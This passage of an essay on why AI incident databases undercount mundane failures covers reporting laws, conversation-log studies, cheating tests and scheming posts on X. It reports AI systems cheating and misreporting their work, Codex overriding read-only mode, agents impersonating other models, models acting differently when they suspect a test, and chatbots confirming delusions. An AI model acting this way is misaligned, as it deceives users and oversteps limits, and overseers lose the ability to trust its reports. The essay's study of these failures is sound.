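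Invented court citations were news at first, and coverage of them may have declined as they became familiar. For many mundane failures, individual cases may never have been newsworthy, so their probability of being reported could have been close to zero from the start. If that probability stayed constant, a count would in principle still show the right trend, but with one or two entries a year nobody could tell growth from chance.

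*Scheming in the wild* reports that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of the cases the paper's researchers found on X. They suggest that such failures are often too technical for a general audience and don't cause an easily measured harm.

The one case that scored 8 was dramatic in a way the others were not. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and the volunteer who maintained it rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice. A journalist could more easily write a story about that than about the agent that invented win rates for a trading strategy it had never tested.

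### What the law requires companies to report

Laws could fill the gap, since a company must report a covered incident even if it is dull. Three laws require AI developers to report incidents, but their thresholds are high.

| Law | When the duty starts | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
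| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

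The later European dates come from a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 but now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay applies to three sections of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duty to report incidents is in another part, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the delayed sections include the rules that define them. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect until those rules start.

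Suppose an AI assistant often says that it has tested a program when it hasn't. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A false claim about a test is normally none of these. If the untested program later shut down a hospital's computers, the company might have to report that event, but it would not have to report the thousands of false claims that had done no obvious damage.

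New York's law does mention deception. The Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

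An assistant that lies to a customer about its work is deceptive, but it isn't getting around the developer's controls. Another case in *Scheming in the wild* comes closer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running in read-only mode. It acknowledged the restriction in its written reasoning, then gave itself more permissions and saved a file anyway. But it would be hard to argue that one unwanted file makes a catastrophe more likely.

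A pattern of lying might matter more than any single lie. If a company's logs showed a model lying about its work in a million sessions, the company might reasonably worry that the model would also lie to the people monitoring it. But the law is written for individual events. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, a report must include the date of the incident, and a pattern of lying has no single date.

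IRMI notes that members of the public in New York may also submit reports, and a new state office will publish annual reports on AI safety. Both features could help outsiders, but they are still tied to critical incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's shorter deadline with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline makes reports arrive sooner but doesn't widen what they cover.

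In Europe, the amendments may at least send more reports to one place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the EU's AI Office will supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and will receive reports of serious incidents involving them. These systems would include the best-known chatbots. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents specifically.

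They also point out that the EU's rules require some providers to monitor their systems after release. Unlike incident reporting, this monitoring could pick up mundane failures. But the rules don't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and still produce failure rates that can't be compared.

### Counting failures without waiting for reports

So the four premises are mostly true of databases built from reports. Companies can also look for failures in their own records, as Sharma and colleagues did with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

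The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these cases, Claude confirmed what seemed to be delusions or supplied made-up information, usually because it agreed too readily with the user. It rarely invented things outright. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain".

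Milder cases were more frequent. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The rate of severe distortion can be turned into a very rough total for a larger chatbot. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, and the rate were the same as for Claude:

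1.2 billion × 0.076% ≈ 912,000 conversations a week

The AIID gained 210 entries between the start of August and mid-November 2026, or about 14 a week. Even if every entry were about this one problem, that would be one entry for every 65,000 of these conversations.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **One conversation per user.** Many people have several a week, so the total is probably too low on this account.
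- **ChatGPT behaves like Claude.** The models differ, and both have changed since December 2025. The error could go either way.
- **People discuss the same subjects.** About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations were about software, where problems were rare. If people use ChatGPT more for personal matters, its rate could be higher.
- **The ratings are accurate.** In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. But confusing "moderate" with "severe" is an error of only one level, and a few such errors could greatly inflate a category this rare.

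Even if nine in ten of the severe ratings were wrong, there would still be about 91,000 cases a week, or 6,500 for each AIID entry. The assumptions would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the database to be close to a complete record.

A second comparison needs no assumptions about ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week and found signs in about 720 of them (0.048 per cent) that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The AIID recorded 362 incidents of all kinds in the whole of 2025.

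Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money because of what they had come to believe, and most expressed no regret. The cases weren't trivial, but each took place in a private conversation with someone who didn't think anything had gone wrong. The true number of cases may be higher, since people who act on bad advice don't always tell the chatbot afterward.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

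Companies and governments can also give AI agents a set of tasks and check how they complete them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. A second AI model reads the first model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flags cheating. The researchers adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It can still miss cases, so they treat the cheating rates they measured as minimums.

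All five leading models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated without being told to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). When researchers asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they acknowledged less than half the time that what they had done was wrong. So asking AI systems to report their own failures would not produce a reliable record either.

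Rates from tests like these can't be multiplied by the number of tasks people give AI agents, because a test of cheating has to offer a chance to cheat, and many ordinary tasks don't.

The overall rate of cheating can also change because people switch models. If everyone used a model that cheated in 1 per cent of a given kind of task, and a tenth of them then switched to a cheaper one that cheated in 60 per cent, the average would rise to about 7 per cent, although neither model had changed. Measuring a trend in cheating therefore requires data on which models people use, as well as a test of each one.

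### What users post on X

*Scheming in the wild* still relies on people to report failures, but not on journalists to pick them up. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user doesn't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

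They searched for posts that mentioned AI along with words suggesting deception, disobedience or shock. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, so that there was some evidence to examine. The search and later steps narrowed the posts down as follows:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model thought might be relevant | 183,420 |
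| Posts that a stronger model scored at 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The stronger model had instructions to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless scheming was more plausible. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely than two human experts agreed with each other. Some of the screenshots could still be fake, or leave out an instruction that explains what the AI system did.

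The AIID added 217 entries of every kind from November 2025 to April 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found more than three times as many incidents from a single family of failures, on one website, in five months. This is evidence that mundane failures leave some record. Many people post about them, and someone who searches for the posts can count them.

### Was scheming really increasing?

Incidents grew from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Some of that growth could have come from people talking more about AI. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. The growth factor for incidents was therefore almost three times that for general discussion of scheming.

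This comparison helps, but it doesn't isolate a change in how AI systems behave. Several more capable coding agents came out during those months, and so did OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could have grown fivefold with no change in the failure rate. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many times an agent could have schemed but didn't.

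People's posting habits may have changed too. Someone who has seen a hundred complaints about a lying chatbot may not bother to write another, but may still post a screenshot of a striking case. Well-documented incidents would then make up a growing share of posts even if AI systems behaved as before. That share grew from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

Fatigue could also have hidden some of the growth. If people became less likely to post about an incident as incidents became common, with the same elasticity as in *New York Times* coverage of riots, the true increase would have been about sixfold instead of 4.9-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would have been 24-fold. Nobody has measured the elasticity for posts on X, and excitement about new agents may have made people more likely to post.

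### Who doesn't post

The researchers think that even on X, most cases probably go unreported. Professional programmers often can't share a conversation because it contains their employer's confidential work. People with less technical knowledge may not realise anything unusual has happened. X also attracts many technology workers and AI enthusiasts, so it probably shows more failures of coding agents than of chatbots used for health advice or schoolwork.

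Successful deception is missing from these reports almost by definition, because users who never become suspicious have nothing to post. In many of the reported cases, the user confronted the AI system and it admitted what it had done. One agent was supposed to start a session with Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours before it confessed. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

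A confession is also weak evidence of motive, because a chatbot asked why it lied may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the cause. The researchers are similarly cautious about cases that rest on a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, and that only developers' internal monitoring could show by how much. People also post on X only about failures they think are worth mentioning. If users come to expect false claims from AI agents, they may stop posting about them even though they lose just as much work. People similarly stopped tweeting about cold weather that still made them miserable.

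### Measured rates can mislead too

A rate from a company's own logs avoids that problem, but the company decides whether to measure it and whether to publish. Anthropic's researchers released their study and the instructions for the rating model, so other companies could repeat it. A company that found a much worse rate would have less reason to publish, so published rates might look better than the typical rate.

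Companies can also lose the data they need. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, which protects users' privacy. To study changes over the previous year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that people had rated, because the company keeps those longer.

In that sample, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk increased, particularly from about June 2025. This could have happened without Claude becoming worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people had less reason to rate conversations in which it had failed at a task, so conversations about personal problems made up more of the sample. They also found more signs of vulnerable users, who may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Even inside the company, the only long record depended on users choosing to give feedback.

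Changes in the test can cause similar confusion, because developers find more failures as their monitoring tools improve. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures on cheating reflect what its current tool can detect and are not an absolute claim about any model.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Scheming in the wild* describes cases in which Google's Gemini wrongly concluded that an ordinary user was testing it and changed its answer accordingly. If models behave better when they suspect a test, and get better at spotting tests, the rate of misbehaviour measured in tests could fall while behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

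Relabelling can also make a failure disappear from the record. A developer might reclassify false claims about completed work as a "known limitation", warn about them in the product's documentation and stop counting them as deception. The new label could be accurate, since an agent may say that it ran a test because it lost track of what it did. But if the label changed from one year to the next, the reported deception rate would fall even if users' experience stayed the same, much as stapler malfunctions left the FDA's public database when they moved to a separate file. Developers could avoid this by counting the behaviour itself, such as cases where an agent said that it ran the tests and the log shows that it didn't, because that definition stays the same from year to year, whatever the cause.

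### Perhaps nobody reports them because they don't matter

Still, incident databases may be right to leave out failures so minor that the people affected don't bother to report them. Editors have limited time, and a record of every flattering answer would be useless to anyone looking for a serious accident.

Adding up small harms is not enough to answer this. If people gave AI agents a billion tasks a week, agents falsely claimed to have finished one in 1,000, and each false claim wasted ten minutes, the waste would total about 167,000 hours a week, or the working week of more than 4,000 people. But if the other tasks saved ten minutes each, the agents would save about 1,000 times as much time as they wasted. Many small failures are just drawbacks of a useful tool, and users can judge for themselves whether to accept them.

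The reply is weaker when harms build up in the same person. A false belief, unlike ten wasted minutes, can shape what someone asks next. Sharma and colleagues found that in most clusters of conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. The user sought reassurance, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Users also can't judge how much a failure harms them if they mistake it for good advice.

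In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. They point out that harm can build up over many conversations without any single message crossing a safety threshold. Checking messages one at a time could miss this buildup, and so could a database whose record begins with the death.

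It is less clear whether the effects of ordinary flattery build up in this way. Cheng and colleagues measured them after one exchange, and they may fade by the next day, or people may learn to discount the flattery. An experiment could give people a more or less flattering chatbot for several months and then ask them how they had handled disagreements. It should also ask their friends and partners, because the participants might be satisfied even if they had handled the disagreements badly.

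Small failures can also add up when many people depend on the same work. When an agent falsely says that it has tested a program, the risk falls on one person if only that person uses it. But if the program is a component in thousands of others, all of their users take on some of the risk without having chosen to rely on an AI agent.

Finally, a harmless failure may have the same cause as a dangerous one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the cases they found to near misses in aviation, which investigators study because they can reveal a fault before it causes a crash. An agent that ignores an instruction not to delete files does little harm in a folder of drafts. If a company then gives it access to a hospital's records, the same failure rate could do much more harm, and the company would have had no warning from a database that left out the earlier deletions.
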